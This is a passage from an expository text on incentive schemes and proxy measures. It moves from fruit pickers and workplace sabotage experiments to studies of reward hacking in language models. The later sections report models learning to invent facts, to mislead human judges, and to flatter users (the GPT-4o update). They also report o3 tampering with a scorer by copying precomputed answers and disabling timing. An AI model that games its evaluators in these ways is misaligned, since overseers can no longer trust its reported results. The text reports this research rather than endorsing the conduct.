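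The whole farm switched on the same day, so no pickers remained on relative pay for comparison. The researchers checked whether output might naturally jump at a certain point in a field's season, or after a picker has had a few weeks of practice. They found no jump at the corresponding point in fields picked under only one scheme, or among pickers who arrived after the switch. Comparing only the ten days before and after the change still shows a slightly smaller rise of about 47%. The managers hadn't warned the pickers, and they reported no other changes in how the farm operated. It seems hard to avoid the conclusion that the pay scheme had a large effect.

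The rate per kilogram fell when piece rates began, and average daily pay hardly changed despite the extra work, although the fastest third of pickers did earn more. The farm needed fewer people to pick the same amount of fruit and moved the others to different tasks.

#### Did faster picking lower quality?

Pickers had to sort fruit as they picked, putting the best into one container for supermarkets and the rest into another for markets. Packhouse inspectors caught some mistakes, but by then nobody could tell who had made them. Sorting was therefore unmeasured work, and Bandiera and colleagues checked whether it got worse.

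They matched packhouse records to 67 combinations of field and day. Pickers had wrongly put 15% of fruit in the better class under relative pay and 12% under piece rates, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. From this and similar comparisons, they conclude that the extra output didn't lower quality.

This claim is too strong. Comparisons of the same fields under both schemes point the other way, to a rise of about 40% in misclassified fruit. That rise isn't statistically significant either, and the margin of error runs from a fall of about 16% to more than a doubling. The records don't clearly show that sorting got worse, but they can't rule out a substantial decline. They also cover only sorting, so they don't show whether the faster pickers bruised more fruit or left more of it on the plants.

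### Why the pickers held back

A picker who cared only about her own pay should have worked almost as hard under relative pay as under piece rates. By picking more she raised the average and so slightly reduced her own pay per kilogram, but there were about 41 pickers in a typical field, so the effect was tiny. If all pickers are alike and average pay is the same under both schemes, the model that Bandiera and colleagues use gives

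$$\frac{\text{effort under relative pay}}{\text{effort under piece rates}} = \sqrt{\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)(1 - \pi)}$$

N is the number of pickers, and π is the weight a picker puts on each colleague's benefit from pay compared with her own. With N = 41 and π = 0, the ratio is 0.988, so the switch to piece rates should have raised output by about 1%, but output rose by more than 50%.

With π = 1, the formula gives zero, because the group's total pay was fixed and pickers who valued each colleague's money as much as their own would have no reason to pick. When Bandiera and colleagues allow for differences in ability, they again find that full cooperation would have produced less fruit than the farm got. The weight that best fits their data is 0.65 for the average picker. With that weight, the simple formula predicts that output rises by 71% under piece rates, close to the actual increase.

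Taken literally, 0.65 means a student cared about each of 40 co-workers nearly two-thirds as much as about herself, which is hard to believe. The figure is also based on the assumption that concern for others explains the entire gap, so anything else that slowed pickers under relative pay would raise the estimate. For example, pickers may not have understood the formula, though those who rated their own mathematical ability higher behaved no differently.

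Friendships provide better evidence. The researchers asked each picker to name up to five friends on the farm, then compared her output on days when she worked near them with her output on other days. Under relative pay, working in a field of average size with all five friends lowered her output by about a fifth. The effect was weaker in larger groups, where one person's work does less harm to each of the others. Under piece rates, friends made no difference. If friends had slowed each other down by chatting, they would have done so under both schemes.

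But a picker might spare her friends because she likes them or because she fears they would retaliate. The published version, *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (2005), tests which motive applies by using a second kind of fruit, which grows on tall, dense plants that hide pickers from one another. Output of this fruit was no lower under relative pay than under piece rates. Pickers held back only when they could see one another, but people acting out of pure kindness would have held back even when hidden.

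This looks like a tacit agreement to work slowly, which lasts only as long as pickers can notice who breaks it. Consistent with this, output fell gradually during the weeks of relative pay, after allowing for field conditions and the pickers' experience, as if the agreement took time to develop. When piece rates replaced relative pay, output also rose most among those who had spent longest under relative pay.

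The pickers watched one another to keep output down, not to improve the work. In the multitask model, an agreement to limit speed has much the same effect as a lower piece rate. It may leave more time for care, but that would be a side effect, because the pickers agreed only on speed.

### Envelopes and office politics

Pickers could protect each other by slowing down, but rivals for a single prize have more reason to sabotage each other. Employers seldom have records of sabotage, so most of the evidence comes from experiments. In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010) had students compete at stuffing envelopes and assess each other's work. The details below come from an earlier version of the paper, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007).

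At that point, they knew of only two studies of sabotage outside the laboratory. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta (2006) found that soccer teams with more reason to win put more effort into both scoring and dirty play, and ended up scoring no more. Drago and Garvey (1998) found in a survey of Australian manufacturing that workers helped each other less when they had more to gain from promotion.

In the envelope experiment, 160 students worked in groups of eight for 30 minutes. For each envelope, a student completed and printed a form letter, addressed the envelope by hand and put the letter inside, which took 60 to 90 seconds. Each student then counted the envelopes in each of the other boxes and rated the quality of one randomly chosen envelope from 0 to 1. An experimenter did the same. Later, a US Postal Service letter carrier counted and rated all the envelopes. The carrier had no interest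 in who won, so this count and these ratings served as the benchmark.

On the piece rate, students earned $1 for each envelope, multiplied by the quality rating. In the tournament, they earned the same amount, and the student with the highest total in the group also won $25. In both conditions, only the experimenter's count and rating affected pay. In a third condition, pay and the prize depended on the average assessment by the experimenter and the seven other students, so a student could improve her chances of winning the prize by reporting that her rivals had done nothing.

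| Average per student | Piece rate | Tournament | Tournament with peer marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes, by the letter carrier's count | 13.7 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| Quality, by the letter carrier's rating | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Envelopes adjusted for quality, letter carrier | 11.1 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| Envelopes adjusted for quality, other students | 11.7 | 11.3 | 7.6 |

The piece-rate column also includes sessions in which the other students' marks counted towards pay. Nobody could gain by marking others down in those sessions, and the results were much the same as in the other piece-rate sessions.

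Without peer marking, the tournament prize raised the number of envelopes students made by 8% over the piece rate, without lowering quality. With peer marking, they made 17% fewer envelopes than in the tournament without it and 10% fewer than on the piece rate, and their work was worse.

Students cheated when it could help them win. Almost 80% of their counts were correct under the piece rate, but fewer than half were correct in the tournament with peer marking. In that tournament, students counted fewer than five envelopes in a rival's box 22 times, including nine counts of zero. They mainly undercounted rivals who had made more envelopes than they had, typically reducing a lead of four envelopes to three. Quality ratings were easier to understate than counts, and students understated them more. Even in the ordinary tournament, where marking a rival down gained them nothing, students' adjusted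 counts were nearly one envelope lower than the letter carrier's.

Peer marking took place after the work was over, so the marking itself can't have reduced the number of envelopes students made. Carpenter and colleagues argue that students made fewer because they expected unfair marks. In the tournament with peer marking, 60% of students expected the others to report their output correctly, compared with nearly everyone in the other conditions. When the researchers control for this expectation, the fall in output disappears.

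This explanation is plausible, but the students answered the question after the marking round. A student who had just given her rivals zeros may have started to suspect them of doing the same, and one who had done sloppy work may have expected a low mark because the work deserved it. The random assignment does show that output fell when peers' marks decided the prize.

The experiment provides little evidence about the multitask problem, because quality counted towards pay in every condition. A student who rushed and smudged the address lost money under both the piece rate and the tournament. The experiment also doesn't compare schemes that cost the same. The $25 prize came on top of the piece rate, and a group of eight students produced 9.4 more quality-adjusted envelopes for an additional $34.40, or about $3.67 per extra envelope. A higher piece rate might have produced the same increase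 for less money.

### Bigger prizes, and calling sabotage by its name

Lazear predicted that a wider gap between prizes would increase both effort and sabotage. *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2011) tested this in a laboratory where people played employer and workers in repeated tournaments. The workers could choose both productive effort and destructive activity, and both increased when the gap was wider.

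Two of their other findings don't follow from Lazear's model. Workers put in more effort when wages were higher, apparently in return for the employer's generosity, even though they were competing for a prize. They also did less harm when the instructions used the word "sabotage", although the wording didn't affect anyone's pay. So some people hold back only when they notice that they are doing something wrong. In a real office the wrongdoing may be easy to miss, because a harsh peer review can look like honest criticism.

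The people playing employers seemed to understand the danger of sabotage, because they chose tournaments more often when it was impossible. When employers and workers could talk, they sometimes agreed on more equal prizes and more output, and this reduced sabotage.

In experiments of this kind, participants usually sabotage others by choosing a number that lowers their output, without having to face them. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* (Flory, Leibbrandt and List, 2016) compared a fixed wage with relative pay in a more natural setting, a call centre where workers telephoned donors. The sample included more than 80 workers and more than 6,500 calls, according to a later version by Flory and Leibbrandt.

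Relative pay made the workers more productive than a fixed wage did, but it also caused considerable cheating and sabotage of co-workers. This supports the laboratory findings with evidence from callers doing a real job, but it doesn't show that relative pay is worse than a piece rate, because the comparison was with a fixed wage. Some of the cheating might have occurred under any scheme that paid for results, while the sabotage is easier to blame on relative pay.

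Flory and colleagues also found that an unexpected bonus substantially reduced the misbehaviour. If callers saw the bonus as a gift and wanted to repay it, their behaviour resembles the response to higher wages that Harbring and Irlenbusch saw in the laboratory. An employer can't rely on this effect indefinitely, however, because workers come to expect a bonus that arrives every month.

### Pickers with no chance of winning

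A tournament can also fail because some people stop trying. In the example of the two pickers, suppose Ana is so much slower than Ben that he picks 15 kilograms more when their luck is equal. Luck can give her an advantage of at most 10 kilograms, so she loses every day and earns nothing extra for picking one more kilogram. On a piece rate, she would still get £1 for it.

Choudhary, Gabriel and Rickman (2020), in *Individual incentives and workers' contracts*, observed something similar among 72 pickers of kinnow, a type of orange, in the Punjab province of Pakistan. The pickers normally earned a fixed 150 rupees a day, worth a little over one pound. After four weeks on this wage, they spent 14 days in a daily tournament and then 14 days on what the study calls a piece rate. In the terms used here it was a bonus above a target. Both schemes came on top of the fixed wage:

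- In the tournament, the three best pickers in each group won 150, 100 and 75 rupees. The next day, the managers posted the winners' names on a board.
- Under the bonus, a picker earned 0.25 rupees for every kilogram beyond 600 in a day. Someone who picked 1,200 kilograms would earn an extra 0.25 × 600 = 150 rupees, the same as the first prize.

Output per hour was about 30% higher under the two incentive schemes than under the fixed wage. It was lower under the tournament than under the bonus, by 8% in the simplest comparison and by about 25% once Choudhary and colleagues allowed for the weather, the condition of the trees and a general trend over time.

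The difference came entirely from the "tied" pickers, whom the exporter had hired for a series of harvests and paid partly in advance. They had worked together since at least the start of the fruit-picking season, while the "untied" pickers were mostly from nearby villages and had come together only for the kinnow harvest. Tied pickers produced 20% to 25% less in the tournament than under the bonus, while untied pickers did about equally well under both schemes. Around the tenth percentile of the tied group, output in the tournament was half as high as under the bonus. Near the top of the group, the tournament made no detectable difference.

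The researchers think the slower tied pickers were discouraged because they knew their colleagues' abilities well enough to realize that the same few people would keep winning. Tied pickers who had fallen far behind the winner one day tended to pick less the next, which supports this explanation. Untied pickers showed no such pattern. An illness or other bad spell lasting several days would produce the same result, but it should affect both groups.

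All the pickers worked under the tournament first, so they may have done better under the bonus partly because they had two more weeks of practice. Practice doesn't easily explain why only the tied group improved, although the groups differed in more than how well their members knew each other. Only 26 of the 72 pickers worked for the full period under both schemes. An experiment that varied how well pickers knew each other would test discouragement more directly than a comparison of two existing groups.

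Competition could also raise output without a financial reward for winning. For five days during the tournament, the two groups worked close enough to shout to each other, and the untied pickers picked nearly 30% more than at other times. They weren't competing with the tied pickers for prizes, but working near them may have spurred them on, as the tied pickers were faster on the whole.

### Where the farm and the laboratory disagree

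On the British farm, workers produced much less under relative pay than under piece rates. In the envelope experiment, students produced slightly more in a tournament than under a piece rate, unless they could mark each other down. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the farm replaced one scheme with the other at about the same average pay, while the experimenters added a prize to an existing piece rate, which should have given the tournament some advantage.

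The relationships between the workers were different too. The fruit pickers lived together for months and could repay a favour or a slight the next day. The students typically knew one or two of the other seven people in the room, and the half-hour job gave them little time to arrange a slowdown. The pay schemes would also have affected effort differently. Under the farm's formula, one picker's restraint benefited everybody else a little, whereas a student who held back would just have let somebody else win the single $25 prize.

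People who expect to keep working together seem more likely to hold back, and strangers competing for a prize seem more likely to cheat. This is a guess from a few very different studies. None of them varied how well workers knew each other while keeping the pay scheme constant, and the callers who sabotaged their colleagues were hardly strangers in the way the students were.

Relative pay should work best when output depends heavily on luck that all the workers share, when they have similar abilities, and when they can't watch or harm one another. It's a poor choice for people who have to help each other or judge each other's work. A piece rate avoids these problems, but workers earn less when the weather is bad or crops are thin.

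The British farm reduced that exposure without relative pay. Its supervisors set a new piece rate each morning based on how much they expected pickers to find in the field. Bandiera and colleagues report that these rates were generally the same as those the relative formula would have produced at the end of the day. Pickers therefore got most of the protection against a bad field, but no longer lowered each other's pay that day by working faster.

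Pickers could still have held back to get a higher rate at the next reset. If so, they should have sped up in their last week, when future rates no longer mattered to them, but they didn't.

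## Experiments that train language models on a proxy reward

The researchers on the British fruit farm had few records of sorting quality. Experiments on language models rarely lack data on quality, because a computer can give every response both a proxy and a gold score. Researchers can also rerun the whole experiment with a different proxy. It is harder for them to know whether the gold reward measures quality correctly.

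Gao and colleagues started this line of work in 2022. Their gold reward model came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human preferences, and had 6 billion parameters, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. They used 90,000 of the gold model's labels to train proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized against the proxies by best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

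### A peak in gold reward

Gold reward rose at first, then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Two short formulas fit the curves well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward is

$$\text{best-of-}n:\; d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning:}\; d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In both formulas, α raises the gain and β determines how strongly further optimization reduces it. The table gives example values for best-of-n with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. The number of draws is calculated from the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n.

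| d | KL divergence (nats) | Draws per prompt | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 1 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.6 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 2 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.8 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 3 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 4 × (0.8 − 0.8) = 0 |

A developer in this example should stop at about 147 draws. Going on to 22,000 would take 150 times as many draws and give worse answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws. It then predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had.

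Under the second formula, gold reward returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks, compared with twice for best-of-n. Reinforcement learning also moves a policy much further for the same improvement. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare the two methods, since a policy can change a lot without affecting either score.

Gao and colleagues think gold reward falls mainly because optimization produces responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. Suppose the longest answers in that data had 300 words, and longer answers were always better. A proxy that learned "longer is better" would keep giving higher scores to answers of 1,000 or 3,000 words, even though the extra words no longer helped. Selecting for lucky errors can't explain the fall, because it only makes gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy, as the earlier example with normally distributed errors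 showed.

Larger proxies gave better results. Under reinforcement learning, β fell as the proxy grew while α stayed about the same, so gold reward peaked higher and later. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from better answers, but gold reward peaked at nearly the same distance for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

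That seems to conflict with the survey of reward hacking by Wang and colleagues, who argue that the problem gets worse as models become more capable. But Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, and they didn't consider either policy capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy. They warn that their curves may not hold for policies that are.

### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and that more data then helped, but they found no tidy formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. The best gain in gold reward that a policy can achieve is roughly

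$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log M\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of gold reward across responses, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, and M is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data.

The reasoning starts from a simplified case in which the gold rewards of all possible responses follow a normal distribution. The best of m responses is then about σ√(2 log m) above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and reveal nothing about the others, so nobody can use them to do better than pick the best of those 2M. The limit on KL divergence imposes a separate ceiling of σ√(2K). Whichever ceiling is lower determines the gain. (The full formula also allows for the fact that only some of the compared responses are relevant to any one prompt.)

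Returns to data diminish very quickly. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. The KL limit should also grow with log M. With ten times as many comparisons, a developer could allow about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence, which for best-of-n means drawing about ten times as many responses.

Aouad and colleagues tested how peak gold reward depends on the amount of data, M, using a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation across ten amounts of data and log M explained 99.0%, though log M did slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) had a clearer advantage when the labels were free of noise. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, so returns to more data diminish whichever of the two logarithmic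 forms is right.

In the theory's simplified case, a policy picks from responses that somebody has already compared, whereas the proxies in the experiment had to score new responses to prompts they had never seen. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the theory's mechanism is correct. The researchers also used the gold reward to find the best number of draws, which a developer who has only the proxy can't do. They chose among or reweighted responses from a fixed policy instead of training a new one. The formula gives the best achievable result, so it doesn't describe how much quality falls when optimization goes too far.

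### Proxy gains that gold reward doesn't back

Wang and colleagues trained policies, and they describe what happened in the language of regulation. In economics, a firm earns *rent* when it gets money by influencing a regulator instead of by producing something people value. Here the policy is the firm and the proxy is the regulator. They put both rewards on a common scale, on which one unit is a standard deviation across the responses of the starting policies, and define

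$$\text{rent} = \text{proxy reward} - \text{gold reward}$$

$$\text{capture index} = 1 - \frac{\text{gain in gold reward}}{\text{gain in proxy reward}}$$

If training raises the proxy reward by 2.0 and the gold reward by 1.18, rent grows by the difference, 0.82, and the capture index is 1 − 1.18/2.0 = 0.41. The index is 0 when the gold reward rises as much as the proxy, 1 when the gold reward doesn't change, and above 1 when the gold reward falls.

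The policies and proxies were open models with 1 to 2 billion parameters from three families: Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI. All the proxies were trained on data from one pool of 111,515 response pairs, to which each family contributed equally. With the same amount of data, the Qwen proxy was clearly the most accurate, so a comparison between proxies might have shown only that a more accurate proxy is harder to exploit. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues trained another Qwen proxy on just 3,000 pairs. The Qwen and Llama proxies they used for reinforcement learning both agreed with the gold reward on 79.8% of test pairs.

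The two gold reward models, one based on a Qwen model and the other on a Llama model, had about 8 billion parameters each. Two judges from Google's Gemma family agreed with the gold models' average score on about 86% of pairs. Claude Haiku 5.5, from another developer, agreed on 87% of the pairs for which it gave a consistent verdict.

Qwen and Llama policies were trained with reinforcement learning against either a Qwen or a Llama proxy, with three runs for each of the four combinations. The table describes the policies after 600 steps.

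| Policy | Proxy | Capture index | KL divergence (nats) | Average response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.41 | 112–119 | 420 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.43 | 112–119 | 847 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.61 | 179–261 | 308 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.66 | 179–261 | 553 |

Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward. The training still did some good, since for the Qwen policy trained with the Qwen proxy, the Gemma judges preferred the final responses to the original ones on about two-thirds of prompts.

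Some rent would appear even if the policy exploited nothing. Both proxies' scores correlated with gold reward at about 0.71. If proxy and gold scores were normally distributed, choosing responses for a high proxy score would raise gold reward by 0.71 for every unit of proxy reward, giving a capture index of 0.29. Best-of-n, which only selects, produced indices of 0.24 to 0.37 at a distance of 4 nats. The 0.29 benchmark is rough, because the correlation among responses to a single prompt may differ, but the final indices after reinforcement learning are all higher. In the first run with the Qwen policy and proxy, the index also rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. Random error that took a constant share of the gain wouldn't produce such a rise.

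The index depended more on the policy than on the proxy. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Llama policy started weaker and had less real quality to gain. It didn't seem to matter whether the policy and the proxy came from the same family. Proxies scored responses from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations too high, but this advantage existed before optimization and hardly grew during it.

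With best-of-64, the average capture index fell from 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 preference pairs to 0.25 for 20,000 pairs and 0.17 for 80,000. Wang and colleagues didn't repeat this comparison with reinforcement learning, which gives a policy more opportunity to find any remaining errors in the proxy.

### Levelling off or falling

In the first Qwen run, gold reward stopped improving around step 370 while the proxy continued to rise. Across the experiments without audits or other remedies, gold reward ended at most about 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. This is much milder than the rise and fall Gao and colleagues found. It resembles the consultant's filler, which costs the client money but removes no substance from the report.

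Wang and colleagues credit the levelling off to the penalty on KL divergence, but their evidence is thin. In one exploratory run with a fifth of the usual penalty, gold reward fell by 0.067, compared with at most 0.007 in runs with heavier penalties. But that fall is within the range of the main experiments, and each of the heavier penalties had only one run.

Gao and colleagues used no penalty in most of their runs, and found that adding one had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gold reward levelled off sooner, but it was no higher at any given distance from the starting model. They caution that this result could depend on their settings. If it holds more widely, the policies in the newer experiments may not have moved far enough from the starting model for gold reward to fall. Differences between the proxies could also explain why it didn't fall.

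Developers can't count on a plateau. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes training against a proxy that had learned to predict an expert model's scores. Overoptimization began within 200 steps in every round. A proxy that had also learned from the expert model's written comments held up better.

### Longer answers with more formatting

Researchers had long noticed that training on human preferences makes answers longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the gain in reward came from length alone. They grouped responses into 20-token length ranges and compared the average reward in each range before and after training.

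Suppose 100-token answers earn an average reward of 1 and 200-token answers earn 2, both before and after training. If training shifts the model from the shorter answers to the longer ones, its average reward doubles only because its answers are longer, since answers of each length score no better than before.

They also trained policies on a reward that measured only how close a response came to a target length. The last two columns show how often OpenAI models simulating human judges preferred the trained policy's answers to the original ones.

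| Preference data | Tokens per answer, before and after | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with the learned reward | Win rate with the length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (questions, human judgments) | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack (technical questions, votes) | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (conversations, synthetic) | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% figure is less reliable than it looks because, on WebGPT, answers before and after training differed so much in length that few length groups contained both. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share of the gain not explained by length was 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain.

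The judges' liking for long answers can't fully explain the win rates. When Singhal and colleagues kept the longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT policy, the selected answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons. Training on the length reward produced shorter answers, averaging 118 tokens, that won 56%. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty ruled out padding by repetition, so the policy had to add descriptive detail to reach the target length. Rewarding a crude measure can sometimes bring real improvements, as when the two tasks in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model are complements.

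Training against a reward model still makes newer models' answers longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard training lengthened Qwen3-8B's answers from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a benchmark of difficult prompts. A method that adjusted the reward for length achieved similar or larger gains in quality with 1,178 tokens, so most of the extra text was probably unnecessary. Simpler corrections can cause other problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found that penalizing length shortened answers but also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions.

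*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all favoured responses with lists, links, bold text and emojis. Biased examples making up less than 1% of the training data were enough to give a reward model a strong bias towards such formatting. Since human evaluators share the preference, collecting more human judgments wouldn't necessarily remove it.

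Wang and colleagues measured how much of the rent came from formatting by stripping it from the final responses, without changing the words, and rescoring them. Formatting accounted for 35% of the growth in rent in the Qwen policy trained with the Qwen proxy and 8% in the Llama policy trained with the same proxy. With the Llama proxy, it accounted for at most 4%, and lists of outside resources accounted for about 5%. Best-of-n showed no rent from formatting, and formatting's share was still negative at step 100 of training. The policy apparently learned to use formatting in ways not found in the starting policy's responses.

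Length is harder to strip out, because shortening a response also changes it in other ways. The researchers instead compared the responses of different lengths that their three runs of each combination gave to the same prompt at the same step. They estimated how rent changed with length and multiplied that by the increase in length over training. Length accounted for 14% to 30% of the growth in rent.

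This estimate is only a correlation, and it overlaps with the effect of formatting because lists make responses longer. Longer responses had slightly higher gold reward for Qwen policies, so some of the added text was useful, but they had lower gold reward for Llama policies. Together, length and the surface habits that Wang and colleagues could remove with rules explain at most about half of the rent.

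Formatting also increased in three open models that people use, Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters. In a comparison of their published versions, the share of responses with formatting rose by 24, 23 and 15 percentage points during the stage of training that used preferences, then stayed flat during a final stage that rewarded answers a program could check. This is what one would expect if preferences favour formatting and automatic checks don't. However, the preference stage trained directly on pairs of responses, without a separate reward model. The comparison also doesn't show that the formatting was unwanted, since someone asking for a recipe may need a numbered list.

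### Inventing answers and avoiding them

The policies' surface habits are fairly easy to spot, but the content of their answers also changed. Wang and colleagues asked them 300 ordinary factual questions and 300 questions about things that don't exist, such as the main provisions of the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". An honest response to a question about an invented item would acknowledge that the policy can't verify it.

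| Policy | Invented details about nonexistent things | Gave no answer to factual questions | Answered factual questions correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Qwen, Qwen proxy | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Qwen, Llama proxy | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama before training | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Llama, Qwen proxy | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Llama, Llama proxy | 30% | 98% | 2% |

Policies trained with the Qwen proxy made up details almost every time. Those trained with the Llama proxy mostly stopped doing so, but they also stopped answering real questions and typically explained how to look up the answer instead. The two proxies were equally accurate on the test pairs, so their accuracy did not predict this difference in behavior.

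Wang and colleagues attribute their results to policies learning whatever a proxy scores highly. Neither proxy distinguished true answers from false ones. The Qwen proxy scored confident, specific claims about half to three-quarters of a standard deviation above honest uncertainty. The Llama proxy rewarded displays of diligence, and in the trained Qwen policy it scored invented details about half a standard deviation below an admission of uncertainty.

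The explanation convincingly accounts for the contrast between the proxies, but two details complicate it. Both policies already invented details most of the time before training, so the Qwen proxy strengthened an existing tendency. The rate of invention changed more under the Llama proxy, where it fell.

Proxy scores at the start of training also didn't always predict how a policy's responses would change. The Llama proxy scored invented details and honest uncertainty about the same on the starting Qwen policy's responses. On the starting Llama policy's responses, it apparently scored invented details 0.56 higher, yet that policy's responses contained far fewer invented details after training. The policy may have learned a third kind of response, the long explanation of how to look something up, which scored better than either. If so, a developer who had checked the proxy only on early responses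 could have missed what training would strengthen.

Sycophancy didn't grow in the same way. The researchers added a wrong suggestion to each factual question, as a user might, and counted how often a policy adopted it. All the policies often did, before and after training, and the rate changed by no more than 9 percentage points. Because the proxies gave about the same score whether or not a response followed the wrong suggestion, the policies didn't learn to agree more. Gold reward was clearly lower for responses that followed it. Wang and colleagues expect sycophancy to grow under a proxy that scores agreement more highly.

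Agreeing with a user apparently freed no effort that would have raised these policies' scores, so the sycophancy results don't show the competition for a fixed budget of effort that Wang and Huang assume. But the policies did answer fewer plain factual questions correctly. The largest drop, from 35% to 2%, was in the Llama policy trained with the Llama proxy. Gold reward on the general prompts hardly fell from its peak in those runs, so a flat average can hide a severe loss on one kind of question, particularly if the prompts used to track training seldom include that kind.

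### When the gold measure can be fooled

The policies in these experiments had 1 to 2 billion parameters, far fewer than the systems most people use. The check on published models extends the finding about formatting to 8 billion parameters, but not the findings about invented details or the capture index. A larger policy might invent fewer details because it has learned more facts, or it might find errors in the proxy that a small one can't.

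The gold reward is also a model. Wang and colleagues' two gold reward models belong to the same series, Skywork-Reward-V2, so they probably share some mistakes. The judges came from other families, but they were also language models and may have similar biases. If a proxy and the gold reward both score a confident tone too highly, for example, the capture index will be too low.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, avoided this problem by using tasks with known answers. The policy either answered a multiple-choice reading comprehension question and argued for its answer, or wrote a program, which a full set of unit tests checked for correctness. They trained models with 7 billion parameters, using reward models for the reading task and rewarding programs that passed the two easiest tests. Those two tests matched people's verdicts nearly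 as well as people matched each other. They then paid people to judge the results.

After training, the share of answers that people accepted as correct rose by 6 or 9 percentage points in reading comprehension, depending on the reward model, and by 14 in programming. The share that were correct barely changed. With one of the reward models, people accepted 41% of wrong reading comprehension answers before training and 65% afterwards. In reading comprehension, the trained model had learned to pick out or make up supporting evidence. In programming, it wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the simple tests people tended to try.

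The evaluators had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens and ten minutes for a program, and they would probably have caught more mistakes with more time. But the people paid to compare responses for training reward models also work quickly. A gold reward model trained on similarly hurried judgments could have scored the new answers as better and missed most of the unearned reward.

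## Score gaming by AI systems in testing and in use

In the experiments above, researchers chose the proxy reward, so they knew exactly which measure training had raised. Outsiders can see a commercial model's answers and test scores, but they rarely know which rewards produced them. Developers know more but choose what to publish.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started withdrawing it four days later.

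OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several reward signals when it trains these models, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and the update's other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

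In a made-up example, a pleasing but wrong answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on user ratings. If user ratings make up 20% of the reward and the primary signal the rest, the pleasing answer scores lower overall (0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4). At 40%, it scores higher (0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = +0.2), and training makes such answers more common. Two changes that each moved 20% of the weight to user ratings would therefore look harmless when tested separately, but together they would increase the number of pleasing but wrong answers. OpenAI says each of its changes had looked beneficial individually.

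OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Its standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some experts who tested the model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. Their response was a poor check because OpenAI judges such trials partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that it had just made into a reward, and a model trained to please users will tend to do well on a test of whether it pleases them.

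OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published a few days earlier, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The later post doesn't compare versions trained with and without the thumbs signal, so it can't show how much of the change came from that signal. But the explanation fits the training experiments above, in which sycophancy hardly grew under proxies that gave agreement no advantage.

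### Coding agents that manipulate the scorer

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes several cases in which OpenAI's o3 interfered with the automatic scoring of its work. In one case, METR, which tests advanced AI systems, asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3 wrote code that found the correct answer the scorer had already computed, then returned that answer as its own result. The code also disabled a step that the scorer needed to time the program properly.

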